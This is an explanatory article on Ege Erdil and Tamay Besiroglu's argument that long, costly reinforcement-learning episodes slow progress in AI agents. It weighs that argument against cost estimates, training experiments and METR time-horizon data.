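# Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on costly long training episodes and slow progress in AI agents

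## What Erdil and Besiroglu said about long tasks and AI timelines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are AI forecasters and the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Both previously worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power, data and money that go into AI models. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch shortly before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. He had met Erdil, then a computer science student in Ankara, on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus, and later hired him. By April 2025 the two had left to start Mechanize.

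Erdil and Besiroglu both expect AI to eventually do everything a person can do in a computer-based job, and they expect very fast economic growth to follow. But they think this will take decades. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) placed himself between Dario Amodei and William Nordhaus. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AI might surpass almost everyone at almost everything within two or three years. Nordhaus, an economist, thought the wait might exceed a century.

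One argument for long AI timelines is that AI agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps, learn largely by trial and error, and each trial on a long task is slow and expensive. If most valuable work consists of long tasks, capable agents should arrive slowly. The parts of this argument appear separately in three interviews and an essay from March and April 2025, but neither Erdil nor Besiroglu combines them when discussing how agents will learn.

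### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

A language model first learns to predict text, which developers call pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Developers place an agent (a model plus the software that lets it act) in an environment. One speaker at AI Engineer, a conference for people who build software with AI, described an environment as a task, a "world" such as a code base with some tools, and a scoring rule. If the task is to repair a bug in a small accounting program, the model reads a file, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. When it stops, the scoring rule runs a set of tests and returns a reward, such as 1 if the program passes them all and 0 if it does not. Researchers call one complete attempt, from first action to reward, an episode or a rollout.

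A single reward provides little information, because a 1 means something different on an easy task than on a hard one. Developers therefore often run several episodes on the same task and compare them. If the model makes eight attempts and three succeed, the average reward is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. The training program then performs an update, which makes the actions in the successful episodes more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, the differences are all zero, and the developers have paid for eight episodes that don't improve the model.

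A larger task might be moving a company's accounts to a new system, which would take a person weeks. Nobody can tell after twenty actions whether the move will work. The reward comes when the new system runs and the books balance, perhaps after 5,000 actions. At ten seconds an action, a twenty-action episode lasts a little over three minutes and a 5,000-action episode lasts almost fourteen hours. An update that depends on the final outcome has to wait until the episode ends.

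According to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks*, General Reasoning, a company that works on this kind of training, says longer episodes also make updates noisier and rewards rarer, and make it harder to work out which actions deserve credit. An episode with one early blunder followed by 4,999 sensible actions earns the same zero as one with 5,000 bad actions. The company therefore trains a second model, called a critic, alongside the first. The critic estimates how well the episode is going while it is still running, so that training does not depend on the final reward alone.

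### The argument in four steps

Only the first step is plainly theirs. The others mix their remarks with inference.

1. Useful jobs need agency over long horizons, that is, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps and to adapt when circumstances change. Both men say so. On 17 April 2025 Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who is also an investor in Mechanize, that AI might still need coherence over very long horizons, and agency, before it could match people at remote work. A month earlier, on Epoch's own podcast, Erdil and Barnett had discussed the same point. Erdil told Matthew Barnett, a colleague with shorter timelines, that the ability to carry out and adapt plans mattered far more to the economy than skill at mathematics.

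2. Models must learn this agency by practising on long tasks. This is partly stated. Erdil told Barnett that he did not expect pre-training alone to be enough. He put the chance above 80% that a trillion tokens (fragments of words) recording models as they made and followed plans could easily close the gap. But nobody had such data. Someone would have to generate it, and he found it very hard to say at what expense. That the recorded tasks must themselves be long is an inference.

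3. Long episodes cost more and return their feedback later. This is inferred. The closest remarks are the one about unknown expense and a comment of Besiroglu's on slow rollouts, which concerned a different kind of model.

4. Each advance in agency therefore takes more computing power and more years. Besiroglu states the conclusion without this premise. He told Patel that big new capabilities had arrived about once for every thousandfold increase in training compute, and that agency might need years of innovation and better hardware. He did not derive either claim from the length of episodes.

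Erdil discussed training most directly in *How Close Are We to AGI?*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode of 28 March 2025. The host asked how developers might train a model to plan over the long term. Erdil's first guess was to copy the original AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from human games before it improved by playing. Developers would collect records of people at work, train the model on them, and hope that it became competent enough to continue with reinforcement learning. Without that initial training, he said, the rewards might be too sparse for the model to make progress.

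Sparse rewards and costly episodes are different concerns, although sparse rewards can also make training costly. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand episodes to produce one success, so longer episodes make each success more expensive. Erdil did not make this connection. He told the Future of Life Institute that his main doubt was whether the human records would contain the right information at all. A model might need the thinking in people's heads, which their outward behaviour does not reveal, much as research papers leave out most of the reasoning that produced them.

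In March, Barnett had proposed nearly the same method, which was to record people working, use the recordings to get reinforcement learning started, and then train on the successful rollouts. Erdil called this probably the most promising approach he could see. So he ranked missing data as the first obstacle, with cost as one unknown within that problem.

In his April essay, Erdil expects AI systems to become slower and more expensive as people give them tasks that involve agency, long contexts and several kinds of input, because agents generate a great deal of reasoning for each action they take. He is writing about the cost of running agents. Since a training episode consists of running the agent, anything that raises this cost also makes episodes more expensive, but Erdil doesn't state that connection.

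### Why Patel expected agency to come cheaply

Patel objected that turning a text predictor into a competent chatbot, ChatGPT, had taken about 1% extra compute on top of pre-training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had also needed only a small fraction of total compute. Both abilities had looked complicated beforehand, and he asked why agency on a computer should be different.

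Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight, from 2025. A developer who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have had to learn to train on tens of thousands of chips, assemble tens of trillions of tokens of text, and make the model fast enough to be useful. Developers also had to distil large models into smaller ones to train them more quickly, he said, "because these rollouts take very long". He suggested that people might likewise look back in three or five years and find that whatever had unlocked agency was fairly simple, even though the work that made it possible had taken years.

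The remark supports the cost argument less than it may seem to. It shows that Besiroglu regards slow episodes as a real obstacle in reinforcement learning, but one that engineers had already overcome by making models cheaper to run. Anyone who trains agents could use the same remedy. His talk of three to five years is also hard to reconcile with a wait of decades, unless agency is only one of several missing abilities. That seems to be his view, since he named full understanding of images and other media as another candidate.

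Patel objected that nobody had a foundation to build on in 2015, whereas now there are pre-trained models and techniques for training them further. Erdil answered with AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo, which had learned board games with no human examples and had impressed people just as much in its day. Researchers then tried the approach on mathematics, and it did not work very well. Erdil said the method behind reasoning models might fail on agency in the same way.

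Patel then cited METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which had found that the length of task models could complete was doubling every seven months. Erdil later objected that such tests have to use compact, closed tasks with clear scores, whereas real research involves huge code bases and vague instructions. When Patel suggested that computer work consists of small errands like booking a flight, Erdil said that one might as well describe all human activity as moving parts of the body. The movements are simple, but combining them is hard.

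Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu answered Patel by pointing to the cost of a training episode. They could naturally have replied that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning was cheap because the problems were short and a program could check the answers at once, and that neither condition holds for weeks of office work. That would have been the strongest use of the cost argument.

### Moravec's paradox and Pokémon

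Erdil and Besiroglu did offer an argument from evolution. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that computers easily do many things that people find hard, such as playing chess or multiplying hundred-digit numbers, but do poorly at perception and movement, which people manage without effort. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but has done little to refine newer skills such as arithmetic.

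Erdil supports this with chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power, as well as better software, to go from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so a gap that wide suggests that most people play chess very inefficiently. In running, by contrast, one healthy person may be only two or three times as fast as another. Erdil's rule of thumb, which he admits has counterexamples, is that evolution has optimized the skills that nearly everyone has to a similar degree, and that these will be hard for machines to match. He and Besiroglu count agency and common sense among these skills.

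The argument is weakest in its assumption that long-term planning is an old skill. Patel thought it was a recent one, since no animal will book a flight and planning is a large part of what separates people from other species. By the logic of the paradox, he argued, AI should therefore pick it up soon. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals but lack language and culture, which let people learn from one another far more efficiently. He thought that giving AI the competences of animals might be enough for artificial general intelligence. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that leading five foragers is an ancient skill but running a company of 100,000 people is a new one, so AI may take over parts of a manager's work early.

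The example was Anthropic's model Claude, which was playing the old video game *Pokémon Red* in early 2025. Erdil said the company had not specifically trained Claude on the game. The internet is full of guides to it, and Claude could have given decent directions to a player lost in the cave called Mount Moon. But Claude itself wandered there for two or three days (the interviews differ). Patel thought the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, but Erdil questioned whether that was easy.

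He had noticed a related failure in games. When something unexpected happens, a language model will often attribute it to a broken game, whereas a person concludes that they took a wrong turn.

Another example from his conversation with Barnett weighs against the cost argument. Colin Fraser, who probes the limits of language models, gave them a directory of numbered files, one of which held a password. The rules said that if a file was empty, every file with a lower number was empty too, and that opening a file cost a dollar. The password must then be in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random until they found it. An episode of this puzzle takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so expensive training cannot explain the models' failure. Erdil similarly concluded that agency and coherence over long contexts are separate abilities and that AI was bad at both. Barnett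 expected models to overcome such problems within a few years, while Erdil thought it would take longer.

### The dates

The forecasts attached to these views differ by milestone and by month.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Erdil | AI able to do any job that people could do remotely | About 30 years | Erdil and Barnett |
| March 2025 | Erdil | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row | About 35 years | Erdil and Barnett |
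| 17 April 2025 | Erdil | AI able to do literally everything remote | Around 2045 | Patel |
| 17 April 2025 | Besiroglu | The same | Sooner than Erdil by five years, or by 20% | Patel |
| 26 April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median of about 20 years, with a 30% chance within ten | Erdil |

Besiroglu's correction implies a date of 2040 or 2041. The title of Patel's episode gives 30 years, which fits neither that date nor Erdil's 2045 but does match what Erdil had told Barnett the month before. Patel used the same round number in his next question, asking why full automation should take "another 30", and neither guest corrected him.

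In a written debate in November 2023, Erdil estimated that it would take 40 years for AI to be able to do any remote job. He told Barnett that he had since come down to 30, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. The essay of 26 April does not explain the further drop to 20. The 30-year and 20-year estimates are for almost the same milestone, so either he changed his mind within weeks or his spoken estimates were imprecise by a decade.

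The essay does show where the 20 years come from. Erdil estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its average exponential rate, it would match that in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and any reasonable slowdown stretches the wait to decades. He then checks the result against computing power. In 20 years, at current trends in chip prices and with $10 trillion of spending a year, the world could run about ten times as much computation as he estimates for all human brains together. Neither calculation includes the cost of training an agent on long tasks, so evidence that such training is cheap would not change his published figures.

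## What a long training episode costs

Four months after the Patel interview, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost of training episodes with Barnett, who had joined them at Mechanize, a company that builds environments for reinforcement learning (RL). In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) tried to work out how much an AI company should pay for a single training task, starting from the computing power the company would use on it.

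### The calculation

The cost of training on one task in one training run is:

tokens per episode × price per token × group size

Erdil and colleagues used a price of $15 per million tokens, which was what xAI then charged for the output of its model Grok 4. They took a group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Group size is the number of attempts at the same task that the training program compares. They also assumed a company would use each task five times across its experiments and final training runs.

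Erdil and Besiroglu put the length of an episode at about 20,000 tokens per task for models on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug fixes from open-source software. In Mechanize's experience, the most advanced training tasks of August 2025 took about 100,000 tokens. They forecast that such tasks would take 500,000 a year later.

| Tokens per episode | One episode | Group of 64 | Five uses |
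|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $0.30 | $19.20 | $96 |
| 100,000 | $1.50 | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |

An episode's cost rises in proportion to its length, which is the third step of the argument about slow progress in agents. But these sums are small for the companies that pay them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment suppliers for Epoch's newsletter in early 2026, cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development that year. At $480 a task, $1 billion would pay for one run on each of about two million tasks of 500,000 tokens.

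DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* by Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026). $1 billion would buy only about that many tasks if episodes were a hundred times longer, at 50 million tokens each. Cost could therefore become a serious obstacle, but only for episodes far longer than the ones Mechanize had in mind.

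Group size may also rise with length, because longer tasks tend to be harder. SemiAnalysis reports that developers use anything from a few attempts per question to hundreds. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a model to succeed in at least 2 or 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. At a 2% success rate, a group of eight attempts has an 85% chance of containing no successes, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance. The company learns nothing from a group with no successes.

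### Longer episodes and cheaper tokens

Erdil and colleagues based the jump from 100,000 to 500,000 tokens on Epoch AI's finding that transcripts were growing fivefold a year. But Epoch's data cover the tokens models use to answer science and mathematics exam questions, and include no agent episodes. Even on exams, the growth was uneven. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used about 3,800 tokens per question in April 2025, five times as many as GPT-4o had eleven months earlier. On another set of mathematics problems, the reasoning model o3 used about a fifth fewer tokens than its predecessor, o1.

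If agent episodes grow fivefold a year and the price of tokens stays constant, the $480 in the table's middle row becomes $2,400 after one year and $12,000 after two. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. With a tenfold fall over two years, the $480 would instead become $1,200. If prices fell fivefold every year, the cost would stay at $480.

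The constant price is probably more accurate here, because companies want to train their newest models, and "equal performance" describes old abilities getting cheaper. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of a given benchmark result falls five- to tenfold a year, but larger models and longer reasoning have offset the saving for anyone who wants better results. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example of both effects. To answer about 27% of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December, but the cost fell only about threefold because each of its tokens was more expensive.

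The example also shows that episodes on a fixed task get shorter as models improve. Average length grows only if developers keep moving to harder tasks.

Hardware has roughly kept up with the assumed growth in episode length. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 over the past year. If episodes became five times longer over the same year, the same share of the world's chips could run about 8% fewer of them.

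### The dispute over the price of an episode

Erdil and colleagues defend the $15 price as an opportunity cost. A company that uses its chips to train a model cannot use them to serve customers, so it gives up the revenue. The $15 price is the right measure of that loss if customers would have bought the tokens the chips could have produced at full price. The loss is smaller if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, or if the company would have had to cut its prices to sell more.

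Running the chips costs even less. Xu Chao (许超) reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that SemiAnalysis analysts, in a July 2026 discussion, put Anthropic's profit margin on pay-per-token sales at 85% or more. If Grok 4 had an 85% margin, the $480 would fall to $72 and the $2,400 to $360. The formula omits some costs, such as the computation for the update itself.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a lower estimate at about the same time, before seeing the Mechanize calculation. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he guessed that a long episode on a hard software task costs between $0.10 and $1, and that a company might run 100 to 1,000 episodes on each task, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task.

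In the discussion that followed, a reader pointed out that the two sides agreed on the number of episodes, 320 (64 attempts times five uses). They differed on the cost of each episode, which Mechanize had put at $7.50. The reader added that hard software tasks often take millions of tokens. Greenblatt replied that companies also train on many smaller tasks, and that the prices customers pay could easily be three times the cost of the computing. He conceded that the gap is much narrower for the hardest tasks.

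Much of the disagreement is about timing. At $5 per million tokens, a third of the Grok price, $0.10 to $1 buys 20,000 to 200,000 tokens. The 100,000 tokens that Mechanize reported for August 2025 fall within that range, so Greenblatt's figures conflict only with the forecast for 2026.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 or 100. The commenter assumed about 100 updates with about 100 episodes each, or 10,000 episodes. That would be the right count for one task only if every update used the same task. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion with Niederman and Yang recorded in about mid-2026, Erdil said that a typical run uses a given task perhaps a couple of times, because a model that sees too little variety does not learn general skills. He described the computing power spent on any one task as fairly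 small. If a company uses a task twice, instead of the five times assumed in 2025, the $2,400 becomes $960 at the full token price.

### Elapsed time

Developers can spend more on chips to run more episodes at once, but this does little to shorten a single episode. Erdil made this point in the same discussion when he noted that training involves many tasks in parallel but not necessarily many in sequence.

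If a model writes 100 tokens a second, an episode of 500,000 tokens takes about 83 minutes. A hundred updates done one after another then take almost six days, whether the company runs 64 episodes at a time or 64,000. That is tolerable, but Niederman and colleagues also describe a test in which models have 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, an old games console. A hundred updates on episodes of that length would take 100 days.

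Models can waste time in ways that token counts do not show. Erdil described a model's habit of running a ten-minute command, keeping only the last ten lines of the output, and rerunning the whole command when those lines lack what it needs. He attributed this to training, which strongly rewards models for saving tokens but hardly at all for saving time.

Episodes in a group finish at different times, and Kourabi and Patel report that long ones leave expensive chips idle. To reduce the waiting, many companies update the model while the slowest episodes are still running, and let those episodes continue. This can double the number of updates in a given period, but it helps little when nearly all the episodes are long or when they depend on slow processes outside the computer. Kourabi and Patel contrast coding, where running and grading 64 attempts at a task costs very little, with biology,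 where a single experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take days.

But work that takes a person a month doesn't necessarily take a model that long. People usually take months or years to develop a console emulator, while the models in the test produced one in a day. These emulators usually started games well but performed badly once play began.

### How much a model learns from each episode

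Oxford philosopher Toby Ord measured the problem in bits of information instead of dollars or hours in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

In pre-training, a model guesses the next token of a text and then sees the correct one. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each guess. Late in training, it already predicts most text well, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits of information remain per token.

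In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit per episode. Reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per episode, so they learned less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that the longest tasks o3 could complete about half the time took a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that the change to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. He quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model trained on month-long projects would gain only one bit a month and called this "a slow way to make progress".

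The success or failure of an episode gives the model at most one bit of information on average, and only when it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 2%, the average falls to about 0.14 bits because failure is so predictable. At Mechanize's figure of $7.50 per episode, a bit then costs about $53, compared with $7.50 at a success rate of one half.

This supports the cost argument better than the dollar figures do, because it explains why a long episode may teach a model no more than a short one. But Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model may not come close to the limit in either kind of training. He adds that a bit that reveals whether a plan worked may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Graders can also award partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful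 bits from a finer score.

Developers already use some of these remedies. Kourabi and Patel describe graders that score the steps of a task as well as its result, and tasks split into parts that are each rewarded separately. Companies also save successful episodes and use them as ordinary training text. A later model can then learn from every token of a success that took an earlier model many attempts. The one-bit limit does not apply to this kind of training, and the company only has to run the search once.

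Epoch AI's February 2026 article responds to a companion piece in which Ord compared two ways of using computing power. He estimated that it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. Epoch AI replied that he had based this on a few points from charts without numbered axes. It also cited a newer training method whose results improved more than twice as steeply with added computing power as the standard method's, though in much smaller experiments than OpenAI's. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning must scale badly, but doesn't affect the calculation about bits.

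Ord expects reinforcement learning to keep producing great skill in the areas that companies train for, but with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. If he is right, automating all remote work would require separate training for many kinds of job. That would multiply the cost of long episodes, but Ord does not estimate by how much.

### Better tasks and larger training runs

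Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu concluded from their calculation that a company spending $2,400 on computing power for a task would be foolish to pay only $100 for the task itself, since a poor task would waste the computing power. They expected companies to hire specialists who would spend months building elaborate tasks, such as running a mock online shop or repairing a large software system under heavy traffic. They did not suggest that the expense would slow progress.

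Two months earlier, they had been even more hopeful. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed increasing reinforcement learning about a thousandfold. DeepSeek-R1 had trained on some 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. They estimated that a training run as large as the biggest pre-training runs would need tasks worth roughly 10,000 years of human work. They called this economically efficient because computing already dominated the cost of training and the extra stage would cost no more than pre-training. To supply the tasks, they suggested asking models to rebuild existing software from a specification, so that a program could check the copy against the original.

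The estimate assumes that an hour of human work takes the same amount of computing to train on whether it belongs to a short task or a long one. Long tasks would therefore need no extra computing for the same hours of work, but they would provide fewer rewards. Ten thousand years of work contains about a billion five-minute problems but only 120,000 month-long projects.

In May 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued in *How to fully automate software engineering* that agents were held back by the narrowness of trained models. They called this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem" and expected richer and more varied environments to fix it. They still thought that full automation of software engineering might come surprisingly late, after AI had taken over a large share of other office jobs. The hurdles they named included grading, but not the price of an episode.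 A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it can't easily judge whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't know what they want.

All three essays also serve the business of Mechanize, which says that it builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI companies. It gains if customers believe that good tasks are scarce and worth thousands of dollars. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the choice of inputs deserves some suspicion, and the full token price, the longer episodes and the five uses all raise the result.

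### Whether companies now pay thousands of dollars per task

The August 2025 essay predicted that within about a year, AI companies would favour quality over quantity and spend a few thousand dollars per task on their main models.

This came true for the best coding tasks. In the July 2026 discussion that Xu reports, the SemiAnalysis analysts said companies were paying more than $10,000 for a single top-quality software task. They expected the leading companies' combined budgets for such training data to exceed $10 billion that year. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic was discussing spending $1 billion on environments over the following year.

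Typical tasks seem to have stayed cheaper. When Barber and Denain asked about prices in early 2026, most of the people they asked put a task between $200 and $2,000, and one said that $20,000 was possible but rare. Environments are a separate expense. A copy of a website cost about $20,000 and a good copy of the messaging program Slack about $300,000, but one copy can serve for hundreds of tasks. In the mid-2026 discussion, Stephen Yang, an engineer at Mechanize, said that companies want cheaper training environments and buy them in very large quantities, which is nearly the opposite of the prediction.

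Greenblatt had agreed with the direction of the forecast but thought it was too high for the average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The lower end of the $200 to $2,000 range fits his view, and the upper end is close to Mechanize's. Those interviews took place some months before the deadline, so typical prices may have risen since.

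## What training experiments and the record of agents show

The cost of training a model to handle long tasks depends on the price of each episode, how many episodes the model needs, and whether those episodes have to be long. Some researchers have tested the last two factors by varying the length of training tasks. The progress of commercial agents since April 2025 offers less direct evidence.

### Experiments that change only the length of a task

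Long tasks are usually harder than short ones in other ways too, so a model's failure on a long task does not show that length was the cause. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of length by building tasks that require the same decision rules and the same kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. Their plain-language summary lists Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. According to labindex's summary of the paper, they worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and checked their results on a 4-billion-parameter model and on commercial models including GPT-5-mini.

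Longer episodes alone made training unstable, and at long horizons training could collapse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of complete successes and the difficulty of telling which actions deserve credit.

The first problem can be severe. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model chooses the right action 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the episode.

| Actions in the task | Success rate | Actions taken per success |
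|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 11 |
| 100 | 37% | 273 |
| 500 | 0.7% | about 76,000 |

The longest task has 50 times as many actions as the shortest, but each success takes almost 7,000 times as much work. This increase is steeper than the cost argument requires, since its third step only needs episodes to become more expensive in proportion to their length. The table overstates the effect because real agents can often recover from a mistake, but it shows why this result is the best experimental support the argument has.

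The table also suggests that training on short tasks first could make long ones practical. If short tasks raise the model's success rate on each action from 99% to 99.9%, the model will complete the 500-action task 61% of the time and need only about 825 actions per success.

Kim and colleagues tried two ways of making tasks effectively shorter, giving the agent larger actions that bundle several steps together and dividing the overall goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved performance. Agents trained this way also did better on longer, unseen versions of the tasks, which the researchers call horizon generalization. This weakens the second step of the argument, that a model must practise on long tasks to become good at them. By labindex's account, however, training eventually collapsed when the researchers lengthened the horizon again.

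### Building long problems out of short ones

In *H1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long problems by chaining short ones from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. In one of their examples, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, which gives $10. In the next question, a wallet costs ten times that answer, and the model has to work out how much more money a girl needs to buy it. The answer, 5, becomes the number of pages in each letter a man writes in the last question, where the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The model earns a reward only if it gives the correct final answer, 1,040.

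They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, another small model, in five stages, starting with single problems, moving to chains of two, and ending with chains of five.

| Problems in the chain | Correct before training | Correct after staged training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.8% |

Training only on chains of five problems brought no improvement on long chains, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. But a model trained on chains of up to four solved 9.2% of the five-problem chains. About nine-tenths of the gain on five-problem chains came before the model trained on them.

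Training on single problems alone did not help much either, raising the score on chains of two from 35% to 39% and not improving it on longer chains. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if errors were independent it should have solved 68.5% of the chains of two, about twice as many as it did. Motwani and colleagues infer that long problems require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, which a model can learn only from problems with more than one part. In their theoretical analysis, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length when a model trains at full length from the start, but only polynomially when the length increases in stages.

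The gains carried over to harder tests. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. The advantage persisted when the researchers allowed 128 attempts per problem, so the model had probably learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *R-Horizon* (2025) presents a similar method of joining short problems, for both training and testing, as a low-cost way to improve reasoning over long horizons.

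Other experiments show less transfer from short tasks to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B learned four-step workflows perfectly by copying correct actions, but completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. Training directly on the longer workflows changed this result. The longer workflows also gave the model more to keep track of, so length may not have been the only difficulty, and copying examples is not reinforcement learning.

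Longer training examples can do harm. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that agents trained with longer horizons became more persistent. This helped them recover from errors, but on easy tasks they kept going after they should have stopped. In some failures, the agent had a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and broke the script while trying to fix the flaw.

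The evidence favours gradual lengthening over either extreme. *KLong* (2026) applies this to much longer tasks. Its method first trains the model to imitate pieces of recorded long tasks, then uses reinforcement learning with time limits that increase in stages. The agent did substantially better than the alternatives on very long tasks. Training is less expensive this way, but the last stages still require long episodes.

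None of these experiments shows how much long-task practice a leading commercial model needs. A model with two or three billion parameters makes mistakes that a large one would not, so a large model's training might become unstable only at much greater lengths. But puzzles are unusually easy to divide into subgoals, and a program can generate endless versions of them at any length, which nobody can do for a company's move to a new accounting system. A chain of five school problems also fits into a single answer, whereas the move might take thousands of actions in software that responds slowly.

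### How fast agents have improved

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the METR time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a month before the Patel interview. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

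In April 2025 Patel quoted a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks that models can complete, and said that by 2030 they might complete tasks that take people a month or a year. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about six and a half months over the whole record but only 4.3 months since 2023. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months and says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

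METR had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about ten hours by November 2026, a quarter of a working week. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, but progress has clearly been faster than the trend Erdil and Besiroglu already doubted.

The pace of progress in AI agents surprised other forecasters too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared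 forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it.

The individual horizons are uncertain, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used, and the November update added longer tasks. The trend is more robust, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

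However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-5 had already passed the easy stretch by August 2025, and the time horizon kept growing quickly, without the slowdown that this uneven difficulty might have caused.

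### Erdil's objection to the measurements

Erdil objected to Patel that METR's tasks are compact and cleanly scored. He gave the example of a task in which someone has scrambled part of a model and the agent must restore most of its performance. A person who could do that would probably make a good researcher, he said, because people with this skill usually have many others, but an AI system may have the skill and lack the rest.

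METR largely accepts the point about its tasks. It describes them as much cleaner than real work and compares the agent to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when the scoring is automatic. It therefore included tasks that call for judgment in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

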